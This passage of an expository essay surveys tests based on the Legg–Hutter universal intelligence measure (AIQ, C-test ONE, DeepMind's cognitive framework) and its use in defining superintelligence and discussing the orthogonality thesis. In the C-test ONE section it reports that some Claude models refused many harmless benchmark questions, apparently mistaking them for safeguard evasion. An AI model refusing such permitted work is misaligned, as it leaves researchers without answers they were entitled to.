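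| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The simpler agents came within about a point and a half of their original scores at every length Vadinský tried. MC-AIXI's scores differed more, but he didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it. He tried 840 combinations, which averaged 35.1 with 1,000 cycles and 47.5 with 100,000. At the longer length, the versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while those that looked further ahead averaged 49.5. Failing to look far enough ahead also kept the simple agents from climbing in Slide. Averages for different groups of settings ranged from 26.8 to 51.9, so an AIQ score measures one configuration of an agent and is weak evidence about the algorithm in general.

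Vadinský also varied the reference machine. Adding observation cells made no significant difference, as Legg and Veness had found. They had also reported similar results when they changed the number of symbols, and so the number of actions, from 5 to 2, 10 or 20. But in Vadinský's runs, average scores with 20 symbols differed significantly from those with fewer, and the ranking of agents changed. He suspected that settings that suited five symbols did not suit the others. He may be right, but the result weakens the main evidence that AIQ is robust to small changes in the reference machine.

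In the full account, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the AIQ test reliable overall but found small differences between agents, which may mean the test's environments are not complex enough. In his review of the alternatives that year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still considered AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

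In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) used AIQ to compare Q-learning with two agents that learn with neural networks. The three agents' scores differed widely after short training, but their maximum scores were similar given enough training. Neural networks can handle far richer environments than the table used by standard Q-learning, so the test probably has few environments where that ability helps. In *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) then tested a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

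### People and a simple algorithm on the same tasks

All these agents are programs, but Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that also covered people and animals. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed their 2010 test for any kind of subject. They called it an "anytime" test because it has to produce a score within whatever time is available. The forum post *AIXI-style IQ tests* describes the basic idea as starting with simple programs and moving to harder ones, skipping uninformative cases such as random environments. The test adapts to the subject, so a capable subject doesn't have to spend long on trivial tasks.

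In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera set out to check a prototype test by giving the same tasks to people and to Q-learning. He started from the view that AI systems' intelligence barely resembled that of humans, and he wanted to see whether the scores would reflect the difference.

The project's environments were small worlds of three, six or nine states with random connections between them. The states that gave rewards or punishments changed along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each world's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Legg and Veness noted that the human participants did no better than basic Q-learning.

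The prototype failed by Insa Cabrera's criterion, since nobody believed that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments caused the failure, because algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns. In a world with nine states and, say, four actions, Q-learning has only 36 numbers to estimate, and a person's knowledge of objects, language and other people doesn't help with the task.

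The failure doesn't refute Υ, which covers all computable environments and not just tiny ones. But it shows that when any test of this kind disagrees with common opinion about who is more intelligent, either one could be wrong. The designers wanted to avoid favouring humans, yet they judged the test by whether humans scored higher. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct.

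Games offered richer environments. In 2011 Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed measuring intelligence through games, with random sampling similar to AIQ's. Researchers have recently returned to games, including the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, to test language models. People usually design these games, however, so a game's weight in the score doesn't depend on program length.

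### Sequences with a known difficulty

Another line of work uses program length without the environments. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998, nine years before *Universal Intelligence*. Test-takers continue letter sequences, as in an IQ test, but short programs generate the sequences, and the length of the shortest program found for each sequence determines its difficulty. One item is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g because two sequences alternate. One goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x), and the other goes forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g).

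Because many rules can fit the same data, the C-test also required that all the short programs that fitted a sequence agree on what came next. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails because the next letter could be c, if the rule is one a, two b's and three c's, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Checking this took a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. They also objected that a test without interaction leaves out exploration, which they consider an important part of intelligence.

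Hernández-Orallo revived the test for language models in his 2026 paper, *Artificiality's First Exam*. The new version, C-test ONE, uses a small language model as the reference machine, and its "programs" are hints written in English. The difficulty of continuing a visible sequence *x* is

$$Kt(x) = \min_{h}\left\{c(h \mid x) + \log_2 \tau\right\}$$

The minimum is over all hints *h* that lead the small model to the right continuation. The term *c* is larger the less probability the model assigns to the hint's wording, given the sequence. For a hint with a probability of one in a million, *c* is about 20 bits. For the hint "Month names reversed", it was 39 bits. When the model can continue the sequence unaided, the hint is empty and *c* is zero. The term τ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes along the way, so 1,024 tokens add 10 bits.

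This is a version of the computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Levin used it to measure the effort of a systematic search through all programs, in which each extra bit doubles the work. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa Cabrera, Hernandez Orallo and colleagues, 2012) lists AIXI among the ideas this search inspired.

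To build the test, a larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented 151 rules, and 107 of them gave consistent sequences. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 sequences had no rival continuation at a similar cost. For 51 of these, Qwen3-14B could produce the continuation when given a hint. Twelve language models then saw the sequences without hints and had to give the next five terms, all correct. These are the results for five of them:

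| Model | Correct on 71 sequences | Difficulty at which accuracy falls below 2/3 | Below 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.3% | 119 bits | 182 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.3% | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.9% | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 8 bits | 11 bits |

The difficulty values come from curves fitted to the 51 sequences that Qwen3-14B could continue. Across all twelve models, difficulty and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.79, so the measure predicts fairly well which sequences models will fail. Counting the characters in a rule's description does nearly as well, at about −0.70. The gap is wider for the six strongest models on the harder half of the sequences, where the correlation is −0.48 for the measure and −0.31 for the character count. Leaving out the running time barely changes the overall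 correlation, which is −0.78 with the hint term alone.

Hernández-Orallo's most ambitious claim is that a weak model can prepare and grade questions that are too hard for much stronger ones. The scale goes up to 380 bits, far above the point where GPT-5.6 Sol fails most of the time. But only ten of the 51 sequences are above 190 bits, and the one whose hint takes the most bits, 367, is questionable. It takes words in turn from four lists, spells them backwards and numbers them, so it begins namygrelc1, yelram2, egoorcs3, tnelis4. One list holds the first words of Christmas carols. The model is given Silent, Jingle and Deck, and has to continue with Joy, but nothing in the sequence rules out another carol, so failing this item is weak evidence of a limit on intelligence. The filter was supposed to reject such cases, but it works only if Gemini generates the rival answers.

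Hernández-Orallo himself found that three of the 51 sequences have a simpler reading than the intended one. In one of them, the models reasonably continued "Mary had a little lamb". Without these three, the correlation rises to −0.84.

Some Claude models refused to answer many of the questions, perhaps because the odd strings looked like attempts to get around their safeguards. Hernández-Orallo let other models answer in their place, so the scores for these Claude models partly reflect the substitutes' answers. For Claude Fable 5.1, substitutes gave about two-fifths of the replies.

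The choice of reference machine matters here too, as expected from Leike and Hutter's theorems. When the smaller Qwen3-8B was the reference machine, it could continue only 32 sequences, and the correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol weakened from −0.65 to −0.27. Hernández-Orallo argues that a language model is at least a meaningful choice, because its probabilities reflect human knowledge. They also reflect a particular culture, since the sequences are in English and mostly about Western subjects.

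His scale is also hard to interpret as search effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solves most sequences at around 120 bits, but no computer could carry out $2^{120}$ steps of blind search. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably assigns the right rule a far higher probability than Qwen3-14B does, so it needs much less search than the rating in bits suggests.

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) try to exclude human culture entirely from a test of frontier models. The test is also based on the theory of program length, and they present it as independent of human questions and expected answers. Hernández-Orallo criticises it for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences without checking for rival continuations. He also notes that when the models were asked for the rule behind a sequence, they mostly gave the equivalent of an instruction to print it, which is correct but explains nothing. SuperARC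 treats knowledge as contamination, whereas C-test ONE makes it part of the reference machine.

### Google DeepMind's human yardstick

Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In 2023 its researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", a series of stages towards artificial general intelligence. It rates systems on how capable and how general they are, mainly by comparison with human abilities. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure, the company's recent work on measurement does not use program length or a reference machine.

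Legg also co-authored the company's 2026 framework, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The framework divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

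An evaluator would test each of a system's faculties with a broad set of tasks, kept private so that the system could not have trained on them. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, such as the 80th for memory and the 30th for attention, instead of a single score. A low percentile in any faculty would suggest that the system cannot do some things that most people can.

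Well under half of people would beat the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so, but they are related in humans, so the real share would be larger. A system that met this standard would be more evenly capable than a typical person.

The framework is of little use for measuring systems above the human range. A system at the top of the human sample in every faculty would get the same percentiles whether it was slightly better than the best participant or a thousand times better. The framework thus brings back the relative scoring that Legg and Hutter had rejected in IQ tests. Relative scoring is an advantage for judging whether a system has reached human level, since the answer no longer depends on how anyone encodes environments as programs.

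Burnell and colleagues keep one principle of the 2007 measure: they judge what a system accomplishes rather than how it works. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they accept that this can make the results harder to interpret. For example, if a system looks up historical events online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

The framework is still mostly a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also say researchers still have to establish how much a weakness in one faculty affects real-world performance.

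### What each test gives up

Each of these tests replaces a different part of the formula:

| Test | Instead of all computable environments | Instead of weights based on *K* | Instead of expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIQ | Random BF programs that run quickly | The chance of drawing each program | Average reward over a fixed episode |
| Anytime prototype | Worlds with three to nine states | Complexity estimated with gzip | Reward within a limited time |
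| C-test ONE | Sequences to continue | Difficulty measured by the cost of a hint | Correct answers, with no actions or rewards |
| 2026 cognitive framework | Tasks for ten human faculties | None | Percentile among human adults |

AIQ stays closest to Υ because it keeps the interaction, the rewards and the preference for short programs, but it excludes environments that need long computation and gives no credit for behaviour that doesn't depend on reward. C-test ONE can rank current language models, but a model that predicts sequences well may still be poor at exploring or at pursuing a goal over many steps. The cognitive framework would cover far more of what people use AI for. It keeps the informal definition's wide range of tasks but none of the formula. None of these tests has produced an estimate of Υ for a frontier model, so any claim about where such a model stands on Legg and Hutter's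 scale is a judgement.

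## How the measure is used to define superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means general ability far above the human level, which implies a scale that extends above human ability. Legg and Hutter's formula provides such a scale, with AIXI at the top, but several writers have had other scales in mind.

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence seems in everyday life to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because people only deal with other people. On the scale he thought suitable for discussing AI, those two are in almost the same place. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, while the village idiot and a chimpanzee are much further apart. Distances on this scale are differences in brain design, whereas Υ depends only on how much reward an agent earns. Small differences in design can go with large differences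 in performance, since a minor one was apparently enough to make Einstein far better at physics. Yudkowsky makes a good case that the human range is narrow, but this doesn't settle how much a better design could achieve.

Dominitz and Manski discuss the formula in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, but they define "superintelligent" differently. For missing data problems, they call a system "superhuman" if it handles the problem better than people do, and "superintelligent" if it somehow solves it. Solving it may be impossible. Nobody can observe how a patient who received treatment B would have done on treatment A, so two theories can disagree about that and still agree about every record in the data. Given only those records, AIXI would never learn which theory is right, and would keep the odds its prior gave them. If superintelligence requires solving such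 problems without a new kind of data, even AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, doesn't qualify.

Companies have used economic measures of human-level AI. The commentator Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, cites OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He also cites a report that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. He objects that economic value changes with demand even when the system stays the same. A translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. Υ avoids this problem because its definition includes the reward in each environment, regardless of what anyone will pay.

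### From the median human to AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* relies on the formula much more. Tim Genewein, Legg, Hutter and eleven other researchers at Google DeepMind wrote it in 2026. They place AI systems on a continuum of intelligence that ends with "universal AI", their name for the theoretical limit of superintelligence, which they define as AIXI. They cite the 2007 paper and Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), for this limit. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but for scenarios in which AI advances very fast, so these citations don't show that Chalmers or Bostrom relied on the formula.

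The continuum has these levels, where ASI stands for artificial general superintelligence:

| Level | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Human-level AGI | Match the median person on most cognitive tasks |
| Between AGI and ASI | Match human experts, without surpassing them, across a broad set of tasks |
| ASI | Outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do or care about |
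| Universal AI | Achieve the highest possible Legg–Hutter score |

The scale defines its first three levels by comparison with people and only the top level by the formula.

Human benchmarks shift as better tools let people do more. People could even match an artificial superintelligence (ASI) at any task by building one and giving it the task. The co-authors therefore limit the technology and knowledge available to the humans in the comparison. An ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and learning of 2010. It must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. For a group of 20,000, that means beating 200,000 years of expert work in a year or less. Such a group is about the size of an entire research field or a large corporation, and the co-authors judge that it could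 not build an ASI.

This definition is much more specific than "far more intelligent than people", but nobody can hold the contest it describes, so an evaluator would have to guess what the experts would have achieved. The nearest real comparison is the record of a whole research field over a decade, and research fields are rarely well coordinated.

The co-authors considered another definition, under which a system counts as ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They rejected it partly because the bar might be far higher, since people who use AI to extend their own abilities could go on contributing for a long time. They also thought it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a powerful ASI, they would still need to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

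They say that their use of the Legg–Hutter score is "not literal", and that they use it to think about what happens when intelligence has to cover larger and larger classes of relevant tasks. But they assume a significant difference in score between AGI and ASI, which the formula doesn't guarantee. Even chess has almost no weight, and a realistic hospital or law court presumably needs a far longer program than chess does. On a simple reference machine, a system could go from average to superb in every human profession and gain almost nothing in Υ from that work. Its score would rise noticeably only if it also improved in the small abstract environments that carry most of the weight. That may well happen, because a better general learner should do better in both, but it assumes that the two sets of abilities improve together.

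If the set of all computable tasks seems too broad, the co-authors suggest limiting it to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that changes only the tasks' probabilities, for example through the choice of reference machine. With either version, the ranking would depend heavily on someone's view of what people care about, which is already how the co-authors define ASI.

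### Comparing AIXI with a language model

*From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with the algorithm that trains it. A scale with today's language models near one end and AIXI at the other should therefore be read as comparing learning systems rather than finished models. The right test would let both learn as they go and average their results over a whole lifetime. A trained model can name the capital of France in its first reply, while AIXI has observed nothing before its first step and would have to guess. Comparing the two would first require giving AIXI the same training data.

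Even then, a specialised system might do better on particular benchmarks. The co-authors argue that AIXI eventually outperforms such a system as the set of tasks broadens towards the full range covered by the Legg–Hutter score.

The formula itself, though, scores a trained model like any other policy, with no adjustment for what it learned beforehand. AIXI has the highest score of all policies, so it scores at least as high as the trained model despite having no prior training. The model's knowledge of France helps only in environments that resemble our world, and these have very little weight on a simple reference machine. The comparison the co-authors recommend is more useful for judging real systems, but it measures something different from Υ.

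They see a practical link between the two. Training a very large model to predict internet text resembles, in a limited way, the prediction half of AIXI, and planning could be added to it. They conclude that the current approach might reach ASI without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they accept that these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive, and that AIXI theory is not the main force behind modern AI.

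The continuum has since appeared in less technical writing. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) begins with "the continuum of general intelligence" and then covers four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. The essay was published in November by the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. The platform's essays give their authors' views, not Google's official position.

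### Whether there is room above people

AIXI has the highest possible score, so anyone who makes worse choices than AIXI, in situations that carry some weight, has a lower one. The size of the gap is unknown, because nobody has measured a human score and no program can compute the maximum. The formula therefore doesn't show that machines could be far more intelligent than people.

The human score is unclear because it would depend on how long a person could think and whether they could use a notebook, a computer or ten thousand colleagues, and the formula specifies none of this. *From AGI to ASI* specifies ten years and the technology of 2010 for its own comparison.

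The size of the gap also depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's result on computable policies implies that if a program could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, that person would score close to the maximum on some reference machine. Such a machine would be contrived, and people probably score well below the maximum on more ordinary ones. But this judgement rests on what we know about human memory and attention, and the formula adds little to it.

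Even a large gap might contain nothing that anyone could build, so evidence about feasible machines has to come from somewhere else.

*From AGI to ASI* lists advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve. These systems can take in several books within seconds, think faster when given more computing power, and hold far more in working memory than people can. Developers can copy a system along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share experience directly, whereas people have to teach each other skills and a good deal is lost in the process.

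The co-authors estimate that "effective compute", which combines hardware, spending and the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, based on yearly growth factors of roughly 1.5, 2.5 and 3 respectively. If that continued for ten years, ten billion instances could run for every one today, more than one for each person alive. Running more copies would not make any single copy more intelligent, but a well-organised collective might achieve things that no copy could alone.

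Performance on particular tasks is more direct evidence of whether machines can surpass people. AlphaGo surpassed people at the board game Go, and AlphaFold at predicting the structure of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* also mentions an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Results like these show that better-than-human performance is possible in those domains. In tic-tac-toe it is impossible, because a careful person already plays perfectly. The room for improvement over people therefore has to be assessed separately for each kind of task, and a single score hides the differences.

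The economist Robin Hanson discussed Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) in a blog post, *Hutter on Singularity*. Hanson reported that Hutter did not know whether a mind could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to just thinking faster, although he was sure there was plenty of room for improvement overall. Hutter had already defined AIXI and proved theorems about it, so he evidently didn't think that a mathematical maximum settled the question.

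*From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote, more confidently describes a plateau at or near human intelligence as unlikely, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". That qualification fits the evidence, because copying, speed and shared memory are strong reasons to think that groups of machines could outperform groups of people, but weaker evidence that a single system could understand things no person could.

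### What would still limit an ASI

A system that far exceeded people would still have limits on what it could know and do, and *From AGI to ASI* lists several kinds. Physics restricts how fast information can travel, how much of it fits in a given space, and how little energy erasing a bit can take. Building things takes time and materials. Experiments that nobody can simulate well enough have to run in real time, so a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designer. Some problems need more computation than any machine could carry out, and others have no computable solution.

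Ignorance is another limit, and the one AIXI theory is most useful for understanding. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it still has to learn about its environment from observations. The co-authors use AIXI to characterise how efficiently any system can learn from data. The formula doesn't include physical limits or the resources computation requires, so these have to be added when analysing a real machine.

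The list is of limited use for forecasting. The co-authors acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the list whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the climate. For example, limits from complexity theory usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and approximate solutions often work well with far less computation.

### What "twice as intelligent" could mean

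Forecasters often talk about amounts of intelligence. Brock cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Brock doubts that intelligence comes in amounts. IQ has no zero point, so someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. He compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz, corundum and diamond are consecutive steps on the scale, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

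Brock draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts are made up of smaller amounts, as a length is. Showing this is a separate task from building a test that produces numbers. Υ adds up rewards, but only because Legg and Hutter defined it that way, which is no evidence that amounts of intelligence add up in the same way.

Ratios of Υ are also easy to change. In the three-environment example, the agent that plays 1, 0, 1, 0 scores 0.00236, nearly eight times the 0.00031 scored by the agent that always plays 0. A fourth environment with a 6-bit program that gives every agent the full reward of 1 would have a weight of 1/64 and add 0.01563 to both scores. The first agent would then score only about 1.13 times as much as the second, although both agents are the same as before and the new environment doesn't test anything.

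"Twice the score" is hard to interpret on the Legg–Hutter measure because no agent can score zero. A zero would mean earning nothing in any environment, and some environments reward every agent. "Twice the score" therefore means twice as far from an unreachable point. In Legg and Veness's AIQ test, an agent that acts at random scores zero, so "twice the score" means twice the lead over that agent.

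Differences between scores are more robust. The addition leaves the gap between the two agents at 0.00205. Alexander and colleagues' result on mixtures also gives differences a meaning, because an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose which of two agents to act as scores exactly halfway between them. So it makes sense to call one gap twice as large as another, as it does for gaps between Celsius temperatures, even though 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

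But this works only for a fixed reference machine. In the example, the agent that alternates scores 0.00104 higher than the random agent on the ordinary machine, but 0.0093 lower on the machine with a 4-bit program for Stay. Until people agree on a machine, "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning on this scale, and "more intelligent" has none for many pairs of agents.

### Exponential growth on a scale with a top

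Υ can't exceed 1, so its growth can't stay exponential. A system that started with 1% of AIXI's score and doubled it every year would need 128% after seven years, but AIXI's score is the maximum. Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. Suppose a system has 90% of AIXI's score and halves its shortfall every year. Its score goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, which looks like slowing progress. Measuring intelligence as 1 divided by the shortfall gives 10, 20 and 40, which is exponential growth. Both units rank all systems in the same order, and nothing in the idea of intelligence gives a reason to prefer either one.

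Altman's formula shows how much the apparent rate of growth depends on what is measured. If resources grow tenfold every year, their logarithm, and so intelligence in his sense, rises by the same amount every year. Nobody knows how either quantity would relate to Υ. *From AGI to ASI* says that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear improvements in intelligence. Better algorithms might achieve much more with the same increase. The paper leaves open whether the capabilities of real systems will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

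*From AGI to ASI* also considers faster growth, in which the growth rate itself could increase as improving AI systems speed up AI research. If the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where it becomes infinite is a singularity. Ray Solomonoff, whose prediction method AIXI uses, discussed this possibility for self-improving AI in 1985. *From AGI to ASI* calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems usually bends such a curve into an S shape long before the singularity, though nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

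Υ cannot become infinite, so an intelligence explosion would have to be an explosion in something else, such as speed, the number of systems or their economic output.

### Speed without more intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter tried to clarify what it could mean for intelligence to explode, a question he thought Chalmers had not addressed. He distinguished an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed and compared what the participants would experience with what ordinary human observers would see.

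*From AGI to ASI* summarises one of his scenarios, in which digital minds live in a virtual world that they continually improve. They still depend on the physical world because they want ever more computing power to support more minds and richer simulations. Death might matter little to them, since a perfect backup could replace anyone who died. As their computers get faster, they and their virtual world speed up together, so the only change they notice may be that the physical world seems to slow down. If they ran a thousand times faster than people, one day outside would last about 2.7 years for them.

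This kind of acceleration leaves Υ unchanged if the agent chooses the same actions. It can raise Υ indirectly if the agent uses the extra computation to make better choices, as a chess program does when it has more time for each move.

Speed itself, however, matters a great deal to people who have to deal with such a system. A machine that thought no better than a good human negotiator or hacker, but a thousand times faster, would have the equivalent of years to prepare a reply that its opponents expected the next day. Υ has no speed requirement, so it would rank the machine and the human equally. *From AGI to ASI* makes up for this by requiring an ASI to work at least ten times as fast as its human competitors.

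## Whether the measure separates capability from goals

How much harm a very capable machine might do depends largely on its goals. A common view in writing on AI risk is that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The Legg–Hutter formula seems to fit this view because it contains no list of good and bad goals, but it scores agents on the reward they collect, not on how well they achieve their own goals. An agent can collect a lot of reward while failing badly at its own goals, or achieve its goals while collecting very little reward.

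### Goals as part of the environment

Because the environment determines what earns reward, two environments can work in the same way but reward opposite things. In Alternate, from the three-environment example, an agent earns $2^{-k}$ at step *k* if its action differs from the previous one. In Repeat, it earns the same amount if its action matches the previous one. Both environments are computable, so both count towards the score.

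Suppose two environments, Alternate and Repeat, each have an 8-bit program. From the second step on, Alternate rewards switching actions and Repeat rewards repeating them. Every action therefore earns a reward in exactly one of the two, and an agent that ignores its rewards gets a combined total of 1/2. An agent that uses its rewards can get 3/4. It switches actions at step 2, learns from the result which environment it is in, and then does what that environment rewards, earning 1/2 in Alternate and 1/4 in Repeat. The formula favours finding out which behaviour is rewarded, rather than alternating or repeating as such. In the same way, an environment that rewards curing patients has a counterpart that rewards harming them, and both contribute to the score.

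This neutrality is imperfect because the weights depend on program length. If Repeat needed 9 bits, always alternating would add 0.00195 to an agent's score, while always repeating would add 0.00098. Reversing a reward rule takes only a short extra instruction, so the weights of two opposite goals can differ only by a limited factor. The weights of unrelated goals can differ far more. A rule that rewards alternating is very short, but one that rewards human flourishing would presumably be very long, so skill at promoting it would add almost nothing to the score.

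### Three claims about goals

Arguments about AI risk can easily run together three claims:

- The measure names no values. This is true by construction, apart from the extra weight on simple reward rules.
- Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, where a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. This is the orthogonality thesis.
- Capable systems are likely to have harmful goals.

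A measure of intelligence can leave goals out even if intelligence and goals are closely linked in every mind that could exist, so leaving them out does not show that the two are independent. Similarly, a tape measure measures height without regard to age, but no newborn baby is two metres tall.

The possibility of a dangerous mind also does not make one likely. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) accepts that a machine could want only paperclips, but points out that this is no reason to expect anyone to build one. It raises a separate concern about the goals that training might produce. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that writers exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by moving from the modest claim about what is possible in theory to a stronger one.

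The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its best-known defence. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. The qualification "more or less" allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

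One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and act on it. David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He suggests that a strong enough desire could override whatever motivation moral beliefs supply, or that high intelligence might not lead to those beliefs at all.

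Bostrom also discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but argues that the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent.

Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis uses neither the Legg–Hutter formula nor AIXI. His definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, but it covers skill in pursuing whatever goal an agent has, whereas their formula covers only skill in collecting reward.

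### Able agents with low scores

Suppose an agent of unlimited ability has only one final goal, to play action 0 as often as possible, just as a paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips. In the three-environment example it behaves exactly like the agent that always plays 0, so it scores 0.00031, less than a quarter of the random agent's score, even though it achieves its own goal perfectly. If its goal were to play 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, it would score nearly eight times as much. Changing only the goal can therefore change the score, so the orthogonality thesis is false if "intelligence" means Υ and the agent has no other reason to seek reward.

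But a paperclip maximiser might seek reward as a means to paperclips. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that its makers will later give it paperclips in proportion to the reward it has collected, and no other way to affect the number of paperclips. Its best plan is to collect as much reward as it can. If it gives the three environments the same odds as the formula does, it gets the highest possible score. It would behave like an agent that values reward for its own sake, except in environments that offer another way to get paperclips. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent ultimately wants reward.

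An agent that wants as little reward as possible gets the lowest possible score, and it needs skill to do so. In the example, it opens with 0, like the top-scoring agent, then keeps repeating itself in Alternate, rests in Slide and plays 1 in Stay. It earns nothing in Alternate, 1/16 in Slide and 1/2 in Stay, for a score of 0.00018, about a seventh of the random agent's. It identifies its environment as quickly as the top-scoring agent, even though it scores lowest.

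### Giving credit for skill at other goals

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that environments can also punish. They argue that an agent that reliably attracts punishment should have negative intelligence. Every agent π has a "dual", written $\bar{\pi}$, which acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Environments have duals too, with the sign of every reward reversed. If an agent can expect 0.3 in some environment, its dual can expect −0.3 in the dual environment. When the reference machine gives every environment the same complexity as its dual, it follows that

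$$\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

Alexander and Hutter show how to turn an ordinary universal machine into one that meets this condition, given a suitable way of encoding histories. Every program on the new machine starts with a keyword, POS or NEG, which determines whether the machine reverses the signs of the rewards. Any environment and its dual then have programs of the same length. Legg and Veness had used a similar technique in the AIQ test.

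An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must equal its own negative and is therefore zero. Alexander and colleagues later proved a kind of converse. If a measure gives zero to every agent whose behaviour would stay the same if rewards and punishments swapped places, then it gives any agent π and its dual opposite scores. The proof uses an agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to act as π or as its dual. Swapping rewards and punishments would not change this agent's behaviour, so it scores zero. Its score is also the average of the scores of π and its dual, so those two scores must sum to zero.

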